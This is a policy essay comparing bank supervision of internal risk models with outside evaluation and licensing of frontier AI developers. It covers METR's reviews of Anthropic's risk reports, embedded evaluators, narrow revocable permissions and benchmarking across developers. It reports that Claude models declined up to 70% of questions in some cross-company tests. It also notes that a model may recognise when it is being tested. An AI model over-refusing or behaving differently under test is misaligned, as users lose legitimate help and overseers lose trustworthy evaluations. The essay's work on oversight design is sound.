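At Anthropic, the staff who write the risk report correspond to a bank's model builders, but the layers of review behind them are less developed than a bank's. Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI, of the report's misalignment assessment. Claude may well spot a weak argument, but it isn't independent of the company or of the models under assessment. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not done so when Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, discussed the report.

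METR has done much of the outside checking. In May it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion but found that the report didn't adequately support it.

One problem was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR criticised the number of people surveyed, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. The report had also counted a missing answer as a "no". The number surveyed matters because if a company asks 15 employees whether a model could replace a researcher and none says yes, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 18% of all employees would say yes. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

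The other main problem, which a larger survey would not have fixed, was that Anthropic's argument was about AI that fully automates research. AI could speed up research dangerously while people still do part of the work.

METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. The lack of such reports is some evidence, since outsiders had been using the model for months. METR still judged the argument inadequate in an updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make.

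Checking the method matters even though both sides agreed about the risk, because the company will use the same method on its next model. A survey that can't detect rapid acceleration will produce the same reassuring result after the acceleration has started.

In November the two disagreed about whether a warning threshold had been reached. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold in Anthropic's July policy has two conditions. The company must observe or expect a rate of improvement in its AI capabilities twice that of the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI's own work rather than, for example, more computing power.

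METR thought that the models Anthropic had on 15 July might already have crossed this threshold, even though their risk was low. METR's estimate that progress had doubled in speed is right at the threshold, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz, so the data can't establish whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Cotra, a METR employee who did not work on the assessment or see the confidential evidence, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

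The words "observe or expect" also leave room for disagreement. On 9 November, Anthropic published its judgment that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it based this second statement on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. Banks have no such choice when they count exceptions, because the Basel Committee defined what counts as one.

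### Evaluators inside the company

The evidence available to METR and Anthropic's control over what METR published both changed greatly during 2026. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked without pay and relied mainly on information from Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the August report. METR's November assessment was much more thorough.

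| METR's work | Evidence | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview, and some tests during ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit the summary |
| Misalignment, October | The internal risk report | Could block or redact the review, but did neither |
| Automated research, November | The internal risk report and extensive other confidential data | Could redact confidential information, and did; METR could disclose that it had |

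On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people had moved into Anthropic's offices. According to the journalist Dmytro Syzov (2026), they have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

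Under the publication terms Syzov describes, Anthropic can't block METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models work. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. For its November assessment, which had begun months earlier, METR describes a broader right that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though not METR's main conclusions about risk.

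Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, explains why access matters in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo argues that testing a finished model just before release is too late, because the worst failures may happen while the company is using the model internally. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't see by testing the model, and the model may recognise the test. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound. A test of a finished model could not have revealed that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for contractors, whereas someone inside the company might have noticed.

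Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulators' practice of placing examiners permanently in the largest banks. The physical setup is similar, but METR's team is there because Anthropic invited it. Bank examiners work for an authority with a legal right to be in the bank, and the bank can't ask them to leave if it dislikes their conclusions.

Funding for this work is growing quickly. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, or at least $400 million a year between them. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. But Accenture's business includes helping companies and governments use AI, so it has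 other reasons to stay on good terms with developers. The ECB's rules for consultants, which separated their inspection teams from their other work, would be a sensible minimum.

### Legal audits and government testers

Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028.

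The Illinois audits will check compliance with the law, so they are closer to a bank's internal audit than to validation. An auditor could confirm that a developer had surveyed its staff as promised without asking whether the survey could support a rating of "very low". METR did ask that question in its May review. It has been careful about the difference. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited any company or was providing meaningful oversight.

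Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design that could cover both questions. The developer would state its safety claims, and evaluators with inside access would try to verify or disprove each one and publish the results. If this design were applied to Anthropic's August report, evaluators would test its eight claims about misalignment one at a time. They could test the claim that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm by switching off a filter without warning and seeing how long the company took to notice. They would have no such direct test for the claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely.

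Governments have their own testers. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute had about 100 technical staff, and the EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in total, many of whom work on policy and law. These teams are substantial for such a new field but small for checking every leading developer in depth, particularly since both have other duties. CAISI, the American testing body, faces the same limit, as the Institute for Security and Technology warned.

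### How much inspection each firm gets

Banks and Anthropic can be roughly compared. *On-site inspections 2018* (2019), published by the European confederation of internal auditors (ECIIA), reports that large banks received between one and four inspections a year, counting every kind. The ECB carried out 78 investigations of internal models in 2024, or about 1.2 per bank if about 65 banks still use such models.

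The ECB's figures don't include team sizes. If each team had six inspectors who spent 4 to 16 weeks at the bank, inspectors would spend 29 to 115 person-weeks a year on each bank's models. METR's six people at Anthropic would provide about 312 person-weeks in a year if they all stayed full-time.

By this measure, Anthropic could soon receive more outside inspection than a large bank's models do. But the comparison is too favorable to AI. It leaves out the inspectors' off-site work, the ECB's permanent supervisory team for each bank, and the validators and auditors whom the bank pays. The six METR staff also have to assess dangers that nobody knows how to measure, whereas a bank inspector usually examines a familiar type of model. And every large bank that uses internal models has to accept inspectors, while an AI developer can mostly refuse to let evaluators inside.

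### Access, people and standards

An evaluator that relies on a developer's goodwill may soften its criticism to keep its access. METR's May review is evidence that this doesn't always happen. Still, the public would not easily find out about a criticism that an evaluator withheld. An evaluator that works unpaid, as METR did in September, doesn't depend on the developer for fees but still depends on it for access.

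Changing who appoints and pays the evaluators should help. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues changed how factories in Gujarat, India, were audited for pollution. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. A regulator could assign AI evaluators in the same way and give them a legal right of access. Rechecking their work would be harder than remeasuring a chimney's emissions, because a second team may reasonably disagree about a risk rating. But it could still catch plain errors, such as the missing survey answer that Anthropic counted as a "no".

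The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Money can attract researchers, but many of the best qualified work for the developers, and evaluators recruited from those firms may share their assumptions. The ECB tried to reduce national bias by having staff from a different country's authority check each report for consistency. AI evaluators could similarly review one another's work, although only a few organisations could do it now.

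The last objection is that evaluators have no agreed standard to audit against. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. Under Apollo's proposal, evaluators avoid this problem by checking a developer's own claims, but a developer can then protect itself by claiming little or by making only claims that are easy to confirm.

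The ECB had a similar problem. It had detailed laws to work from, but national supervisors interpreted them differently. It published a first guide to its own interpretation in February 2017, just before the inspections began, and received 1,103 comments when it consulted on a revised version the next year. It then used what inspectors had learned to improve the guide, and finished the consolidated text in October 2019, shortly before the inspections ended. AI regulators could similarly start with rules based on criticisms that evaluators have already made. Following METR's May review, for example, they could require developers to survey more staff, offer them finer choices of answer, and report evidence that would reveal acceleration early.

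## Permissions that are narrow and can be withdrawn

An inspection changes little unless the supervisor can act on the result. Bank supervisors can act because a bank needs their permission to use its own model to calculate how much capital it must hold. They give this permission for one part of the business at a time, attach conditions to it, and can withdraw it.

### How a bank gets and keeps permission

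To apply, a bank sends its supervisor the model's documentation, its validators' findings and a record of how the model has performed. For a trading model, the Basel Committee asks for a year of test results. The supervisor can reject the model, approve it, or approve it on the condition that the bank adds a margin to its estimates until it has better data.

Permission to model trading losses covers a single trading desk, which is a group of traders who run one line of business, such as company bonds. A bank with one weak desk can therefore keep using its models elsewhere. Britain's bank regulator, the PRA, also plans to grant permission desk by desk. A desk that could lose money when a company defaults needs a second permission to model that risk, and can apply only after its model of price movements has passed.

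Under European rules adopted in 2014, a bank that has won approval for a cautious model needs fresh approval to replace it with a more generous one if the change would lower the risk-weighted assets of the affected loans by 15% or more. The bank also may not split one large change into several small ones. Otherwise, three successive cuts of 14% would lower the total by 36% without reaching the threshold.

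A supervisor that finds a weakness often starts by demanding extra capital. In 2017, New Zealand's central bank found that Westpac's local bank had been using many models without approval. The central bank raised Westpac's minimum capital ratio by two percentage points and gave it 18 months to fix the problems. Westpac kept its permission to use internal models, and the extra requirement ended about two years later.

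The bank in the opening example has $363 million of risk-weighted assets under its own model. Adding two percentage points to its requirement would raise its minimum capital from $29.1 million to $36.3 million, while returning to the standard weights would raise it to $40 million. The add-on therefore penalizes the bank for the weakness by removing about two-thirds of what it gains from its model, but leaves the rest, which it would lose if it had to return to the standard weights.

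### The test for trading desks

Banks retest every trading desk each quarter under the Basel rules published by the BIS. One test compares the daily profit or loss calculated by the risk model with that from a full revaluation of the same positions, over 250 trading days. The model's figure reflects only the prices and rates included in the model, whereas the revaluation uses the same methods the bank uses to report its profits.

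A large difference between the model's result and a full revaluation means the model leaves out something important. Suppose a desk owns company bonds, but its model tracks only general interest rates. When investors lose confidence in companies, the full revaluation shows a loss and the model shows almost none.

The bank summarises the comparison with two statistics. To calculate the rank correlation, it ranks the 250 days from worst to best under each version and measures how well the rankings agree, where 1 is perfect agreement. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If the full revaluation shows a loss of more than $1 million on 50 days and the model shows one on 25, the gap at that point is (50 − 25) ÷ 250, or 0.10.

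| Zone | Result | Consequence for the desk |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Correlation above 0.80 and gap below 0.09 | The model sets its capital |
| Amber | Anything between green and red | The model sets its capital, plus a surcharge |
| Red | Correlation below 0.70 or gap above 0.12 | The standardised approach sets its capital |

The gap matters because a model that halved every gain and loss would still rank the days perfectly. If the desk's results followed a normal distribution, that model's gap would be about 0.16 and the desk would fail. But a model that understated every gain and loss by 30% would have a gap of about 0.085, which is still in the green zone.

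The desk's own backtest would detect some of these models. It allows up to 12 exceptions a year at the 99% level and 30 at the 97.5% level. If the desk's value-at-risk were also 30% too low, the desk would exceed the 99% limit in about half of all years. A desk that enters the red zone can use its model again only once it is back in the green zone and has stayed within the backtesting limits for the past 12 months.

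These thresholds are lenient, but a desk that fails them has little room to dispute the result. The main exception is in crises, when severe stress can make sound models fail at several banks at once. Supervisors may then let desks keep using the models while the banks update them. This is reasonable for an accurate model, but it weakens the threat of withdrawal under the conditions where Begley and colleagues found the most underreporting.

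A bank also loses the use of all its trading models if less than 10% of its capital requirement for trading comes from desks that pass.

### ANZ loses a permission

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Reserve Bank censures ANZ* (2019) describes a complete withdrawal of permission for one type of risk. ANZ New Zealand was one of four banks in the country with permission to use internal models. In 2014 it stopped using its approved model for operational risk. According to ANZ's *Operational Risk Capital non-compliance* (2019), the bank did this without the regulator's approval, kept the model's last result, and adjusted it every year for the growth of the business. Its directors kept signing statements that the bank met its conditions. The bank discovered the mistake in April 2019, during a review that the Reserve Bank had encouraged, and reported it.

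ANZ kept its lending models, but the standardised approach raised its minimum capital for operational risk by about 60%, to NZ$760 million. The increase of about NZ$285 million was less than two months' profit for a bank that earned roughly NZ$2 billion a year.

The Reserve Bank could withdraw ANZ's permission to use the model without endangering ANZ or its customers, because a standard formula was ready to replace the model and ANZ could afford the extra capital. The Reserve Bank had to show only that ANZ wasn't using the approved model, not that the old estimate was too low. It was also already proposing to end the use of these models at every bank. If closing ANZ had been the only penalty available, the Reserve Bank would almost certainly not have imposed it.

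Full withdrawals have been rare, partly because milder remedies usually work. After its review, the ECB restricted or adjusted the use of many models but generally let banks keep them. Withdrawing permission for a large lending portfolio could also require far more capital than ANZ needed, and the bank might have to raise it just after investors learned that its model was bad. Supervisors may also be reluctant to admit that they were wrong to approve the model.

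ANZ lost its permission after reporting its own mistake, so other banks may conclude that it is safer not to look for mistakes. A regulator can reduce this problem by penalising concealment more heavily than the original fault.

### Narrow permissions for AI

An AI regulator could agree to rely on a developer's assessment for just one danger, one family of models and one kind of use. A developer might have good evidence about biological weapons but little about whether its models would escape human control. A model that is safe in a chat window may be dangerous when it operates laboratory equipment. Everything outside the permission would stay at its default tier.

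The regulator would have to define where a model family ends. For instance, the permission could exclude any version that scores more than five points above the approved one on the relevant test, or that has tools the approved one lacked. The comparison should always be with the approved version, not the latest one, so that a developer can't extend the permission to a much more capable model through a series of small steps. A rule like this would also settle which changes are material, which Kwon and Casper think European law leaves developers to judge.

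The permission should list the events that would end it. An incident by itself is a poor trigger, because the developers that search hardest for incidents find the most. Better triggers are hiding an incident and a failed replication, in which an outside team repeats the developer's main experiment and gets a clearly different result.

A single missed forecast shouldn't end the permission. If a developer gives a 90% range for each of ten test scores, and its ranges are accurate, it still has a 65% chance of missing at least one score. It has only a 7% chance of missing three or more, compared with 83% for a developer whose ranges contain the true score only 60% of the time. These figures assume that the misses are independent, which they often won't be when all ten scores are for the same model.

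### Heron from approval to withdrawal

Heron, the hypothetical model that scored 70% on the regulator's biology test, belongs in Tier 3 by default. The regulator moved it to Tier 2 because of the results of its developer's laboratory trial, and the move saves $600 million a year. Suppose the permission lasts a year and covers only biological risk, only versions that score 75% or less, and only text conversations on the developer's own servers.

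| Month | What happens | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| January | The regulator accepts the developer's trial | Moves Heron to Tier 2 |
| April | An update scores 79%, although the developer forecast 68% to 74% | Keeps the update in Tier 3 and leaves the original in Tier 2 |
| July | An outside team repeats the trial with 200 beginners; 30 of the 100 using Heron succeed, against 14 of the 100 using a search engine | Gives the developer two weeks to explain the difference |
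| August | The developer has no good explanation | Withdraws the permission and returns Heron to Tier 3 |

If Heron made no difference, a gap as wide as July's would appear less than 1% of the time. Suppose the developer's own trial had only 20 people in each group. A trial that small would usually miss an effect of this size, so the developer may have been honest, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that it was dishonest.

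Withdrawing the permission costs the developer $50 million a month, and vetted customers such as hospitals can still use Heron. If Heron earns $5 billion a year, taking it off the market would cost about $417 million a month and cut off every customer. A regulator that could only take Heron off the market might wait for a third trial while the public kept using the model. Even the quicker withdrawal comes after about six months of public access and can't undo whatever people learned from Heron in that time.

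The developer could apply again with better filters and a larger trial. The regulator might also recheck the same team's other assessments, but it shouldn't cancel them automatically, because a mistake in a biology trial is weak evidence of a problem with a hacking test that the regulator ran itself.

### What the American government has done

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The scheme was voluntary, and Just Security pointed out that the order did not require licensing and cited no statute that would have allowed such a requirement.

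On 12 June the government used a stronger power, imposing export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, over possible security concerns. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action on Fable 5 as a ban on foreigners using the model. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reports that, in practice, the controls forced Anthropic to take both models off the market entirely. The models returned on 1 July.

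By then, OpenAI had agreed under government pressure to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). This narrower measure was much like the vetted access in Tier 3.

Both restrictions could be reversed, but neither followed a published test. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described case-by-case interventions without clear rules. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covered as one of the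 unknowns.

The June episode complicates the lesson from banks, because a regulator with an all-or-nothing power did use it quickly. But without a stated trigger for withdrawal, a developer can't tell what evidence would let it keep or regain its permission, so it has more reason to stay on good terms with officials than to improve its risk assessments.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could arrange evaluations of advanced models and block dangerous ones. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

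| Bill | Main powers | How narrow the powers are |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent organisations evaluate models; the government can block dangerous ones | Mostly all-or-nothing, with no binding federal safety standards to fall back on |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | All-or-nothing, unless the regulator can approve a model with conditions |
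| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside companies; the government sets safety standards and can block or halt models | The closest to narrow, because the government could require specific changes |

The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, based developers' duties, including independent audits, on their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised it. Targeted News Service reported that Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. That act would turn the administration's improvised approvals into a formal licensing system, which would at least give them a legal basis.

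The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would impose civil penalties for violations and reserve emergency powers for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or require people to oversee its research. These are useful intermediate penalties. The government's safety standards would apply whether or not it trusted a developer's own assessment.

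But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, while the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. Until then, the government would have this drastic power without most of the milder ones. Congress could avoid this by including a simple default schedule in the law from the first day.

As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three bills sets up permissions that each cover a single danger, though a regulator might be able to create them under the SAFE AI Act's standards. Two earlier proposals also centred on stopping models. A House "kill switch" bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The word "restrict" leaves some room for narrower orders. A Senate draft would combine a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for developers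 (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Someone also has to produce the evidence for withdrawing a permission. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills rely on independent organisations, and the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology, in its critique of a different framework, suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers. A regulator would find it easier to defend a withdrawal in court if its own staff had run the decisive test.

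### Models that nobody can recall

Withdrawing permission works only while the developer controls the model. Once the parameters are public, a regulator can still stop the developer from issuing updates and order hosting companies to take the model down, but people who already have copies can train away the safeguards.

A regulator should require stronger evidence before letting a developer publish a model's parameters than before letting it offer the same model on its own servers, because publication can't be reversed. The regulator could get some of that evidence by making the developer run the model on its own servers first. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the developer's assessment is badly wrong, and six months of use would reveal 60% of such errors. Waiting would then lower the chance of an irreversible mistake from 5% to 2%, but it would also delay researchers who want to study the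 model. Use on the developer's servers would reveal little about what happens when people modify the model, so the developer should have to test that separately by training copies to ignore their safeguards.

Foreign models are harder to deal with. The White House framework leaves out open models, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying it was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. A regulator can't withdraw permission from a company that never needed it. If people can already download a model that gives the same dangerous help, keeping an American model's parameters private prevents little extra harm. A regulator could make an exception in such cases, but only after giving both models the same tests. It should also refuse the exception to any model that scores even slightly higher than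 the one already available, or each release would justify a slightly more dangerous one.

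## Comparing risk judgments across developers

A supervisor who examines one firm at a time may not notice that its risk estimates are unusually low. Low estimates are easier to spot when several firms have estimated the same risk. Banks rarely own identical assets, so supervisors invent portfolios and ask every bank to run its own model on them.

### The same portfolio for every bank

The supervisors give every bank the same list of loans or trades. Each bank treats them as its own and reports the risk its model calculates. The supervisors use the median answer as a benchmark and ask banks far from it to explain why their answers differ. Because the portfolio is identical, any variation must come from the models, from national rules, or from banks misreading the instructions.

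The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (July 2013) reports the first large exercise on lending. The Committee sent 32 large banks a list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each bank gave estimates only for borrowers it had business with, so it couldn't easily invent careful-looking figures for the exercise.

The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. To measure the effect on capital ratios, the Committee assumed that every bank had a ratio of 10%, then replaced each bank's risk weights for these kinds of borrower with the median. One bank's ratio fell to 7.8% and another's rose to 11.8%, though 22 of the 32 stayed within one percentage point of 10%.

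To find the source of the spread, the Committee then replaced one of each bank's two estimates with the median value, kept the other unchanged, and measured how much the banks' risk weights still differed.

| Borrowers | Spread as reported | With the same default estimates | With the same loss estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 110% | 57% | 31% |
| Banks | 43% | 31% | 24% |
| Companies | 22% | 16% | 14% |

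Spread here means the standard deviation of banks' typical distance from the median. For every kind of borrower, it shrank more when banks used the same estimate of the loss on a default than when they used the same estimate of the chance of default. These borrowers seldom default, so banks had few losses to learn from, and many assigned the same loss figure to almost every borrower.

An unusual estimate wasn't necessarily wrong. Supervisors visited 12 of the banks and found that some outliers had applied data on medium-sized companies to very large ones. Others had used judgment to adjust their estimates because they had so little data.

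Trading models differed too. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (December 2013) describes a second trading exercise, in which 17 banks calculated capital requirements for the same large portfolio. Their results ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million. About a third of the spread came from simple differences in method, which the Committee removed by recalculating value-at-risk for every bank with the same length of past data, the same treatment of ten-day losses and the same method of finding the worst 1% of outcomes. The rest came from differences in the daily gains and losses that banks' systems had calculated for identical positions.

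The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision across the European Union, routinely runs these benchmarking exercises. The EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers 43 banks in 13 countries and 105 financial instruments. Banks first report what each instrument is worth, so that supervisors can catch misread instructions before the banks calculate risk. The EBA measures the spread in the banks' reported figures as (Q3 − Q1) ÷ (Q3 + Q1), where a quarter of banks report less than Q1 and a quarter report more than Q3.

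For value-at-risk, the average spread was 14%, so the third quartile (Q3) was about a third higher than the first (Q1). For the charge that covers defaults and downgrades, which is harder to model, the spread was 43%, and Q3 was two and a half times Q1. The value-at-risk spread was 18% in 2020 and 27% in 2021, though the EBA links the 2021 peak to volatile markets during the pandemic. There was no round for internal trading models in 2026, because most of the banks that use them are expected to switch to the standardised approach.

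Supervisors also have to decide which outliers are a problem. The EBA's *Report on the 2025 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) gives their assessments of banks' estimates for lending, mostly for real loans. In several kinds of lending, supervisors judged 10% to 13% of estimates to be unjustifiably low, but they rarely judged more than 5% to be unjustifiably high. This imbalance fits banks' incentive to report low figures. But supervisors may also look harder for low estimates, since European law requires them to correct only those.

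### Banks that shared the same loans

Large companies often borrow from several banks through a single shared loan, which lets researchers compare different banks' risk estimates for the same real loan. American regulators collect data on these loans, and since 2009 the largest banks have had to report their own risk estimates for each one. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) uses these reports to compare 15 banks' estimates for 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013.

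The comparison focused on a borrower's probability of default because it shouldn't depend on which bank is estimating it. The loss after a default can depend on the bank, since some banks are better at recovering their money.

For each loan in each quarter, Plosser and Santos measured how far each bank's estimate of the probability of default was from the median of the banks reporting on that loan. The lowest bank averaged 25% below the median, and the highest averaged 69% above it. Banks with less capital reported lower estimates. A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with an estimate 0.07 percentage points lower, on loans with an average estimate of about 2.5%.

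The link between low capital and lower risk estimates remained when Plosser and Santos controlled for each bank's lasting habits, so it probably doesn't just reflect a more relaxed attitude to risk at banks with little capital. It was also stronger for large loans and for private companies, where banks have more room for judgment. For new loans, the link was even stronger among the banks that had arranged them, which also had fees and a customer relationship to gain. This is some evidence against the possibility that banks with little capital joined only the loans they were unusually optimistic about.

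The default estimates of banks with little capital also explained less of the interest they charged, so these banks apparently knew things about their borrowers that their estimates did not reflect. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), the published version of the study, reports the same result.

The evidence has limits. Plosser and Santos didn't compare the estimates with later defaults, so their study shows which banks gave lower estimates than their peers, not whose estimates were accurate. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates didn't yet determine their capital requirements. The link between capital and the estimates also wasn't statistically significant for American banks alone on one of the two measures of capital. Still, the result agrees with the German study, which did check estimates against defaults.

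### What existing AI comparisons measure

AI developers each rate their own models, so their published ratings can't be compared in this way. If one developer rates its biological risk "low" and another "very low", both may be right, because their models differ in ability, safeguards and users. Banks' overall figures also reflect real differences. In the July 2013 report, the Basel Committee estimated that up to three quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights for lending came from differences in what they owned.

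Three existing exercises compare developers, but none compares their judgments of the same risk. In one of them, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their own safety tests on each other's public models in the summer of 2025 and published the results in August. Anthropic looked for behaviour such as flattering users, cooperating with misuse and undermining oversight. OpenAI tested, among other things, how often Claude models made up facts. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some of these tests, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

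A rival developer is a good tester because it has the skill to find faults and little reason to overlook them. But these tests compared how models behaved and did not collect either company's estimate of how likely a catastrophe was.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. The companies couldn't veto the public report, but any of them could have quietly withdrawn before approving the release of its information. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The public report gives METR's own judgment about the four companies rather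 than comparing the judgments the companies made themselves.

In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts grades each company's practices, including its risk assessments, safety framework and openness. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received the highest overall grade of the seven companies, a C+. Such grades can embarrass a company into publishing more, but a company can follow good practices and still underestimate risk.

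### One dossier and five sealed answers

To compare developers' judgments of risk, a regulator could give every developer the same dossier on an imagined model. The dossier would describe the model's test scores, expected users and safeguards, and how well those safeguards had resisted attack. An older real model would provide richer evidence, but its own developer would know more about it than the others, and every developer would know what had happened after its release.

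The regulator would ask for numbers. For hacking, it might ask how many serious attempts a year criminals would make to use Wren for an attack causing over $1 billion of damage, what share would get past the safeguards, what share of those would succeed, and how much damage a successful attack would do on average. Developers would submit sealed answers on the same day, with their reasons, and the regulator would publish the spread. Suppose five developers give these answers:

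| Developer | Attempts a year | Share that get past safeguards | Share of those that succeed | Successful attacks a year | Damage per attack | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5% | 1% | 0.01 | $2bn | $20m |
| B | 40 | 10% | 1% | 0.04 | $2bn | $80m |
| C | 20 | 10% | 1% | 0.02 | $3bn | $60m |
| D | 20 | 20% | 2% | 0.08 | $5bn | $400m |
| E | 10 | 2% | 1% | 0.002 | $1.5bn | $3m |

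Developer D expects 40 times as many successful attacks as E. The regulator can look for the reason as the Basel Committee did, by replacing all five developers' answers to one question at a time with the median. If they all used the median of 10% for the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, the highest estimate of successful attacks would be four times the lowest. If they agreed on the number of attempts, or on the share that succeed once past the safeguards, it would still be 20 times the lowest. The regulator would therefore learn most by paying an outside team to attack safeguards like Wren's.

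D and E would have to explain their answers. E can't reply that its own filters are better, because the question is about Wren's. E might say that it has run similar filters for a year and seen very few failures. D might say that it searched its logs more thoroughly and found many failures. Both could be honest, since each has learned about safeguards from its own models. The regulator could then ask both for the data.

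A developer has no approved statistical model to run on the dossier, so it could be cautious about Wren and optimistic about its own products. The regulator could check for this by comparing the developer's assessment of Wren with its assessment of its own products. If E's own risk report assumed that only 0.5% of attempts get past its filters, E would have to show why its filters are four times as good as Wren's.

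The regulator would also have to make participation compulsory, as it is for European banks that use internal models. If E could leave quietly, as companies could in METR's pilot, the published range would shrink from fortyfold to eightfold, and outsiders would not know why.

### When every answer is too low

Suppose that Wren would really lead to 0.1 successful attacks a year. All five developers' estimates are then too low, and their median of 0.02 is a fifth of the true figure. D's estimate is the closest, though it looks like an exaggeration next to the others. If all five answered 0.02 the following year, they would agree but still underestimate the risk by a factor of five.

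The Basel Committee noted in its lending exercise that the true level of risk was unknown, and that two banks could report identical figures that were both wrong. AI developers may also be wrong in the same direction, because they read the same research, use similar tests, hire from one another and all gain from low estimates.

Regulators can at least check banks' estimates against actual defaults. When the EBA compared banks' default estimates with default rates over the previous ten years, the estimates were higher on average for every kind of lending it examined. This is some evidence that European banks are not collectively too optimistic, although those ten years were fairly calm and may not include a recession severe enough to test the estimates.

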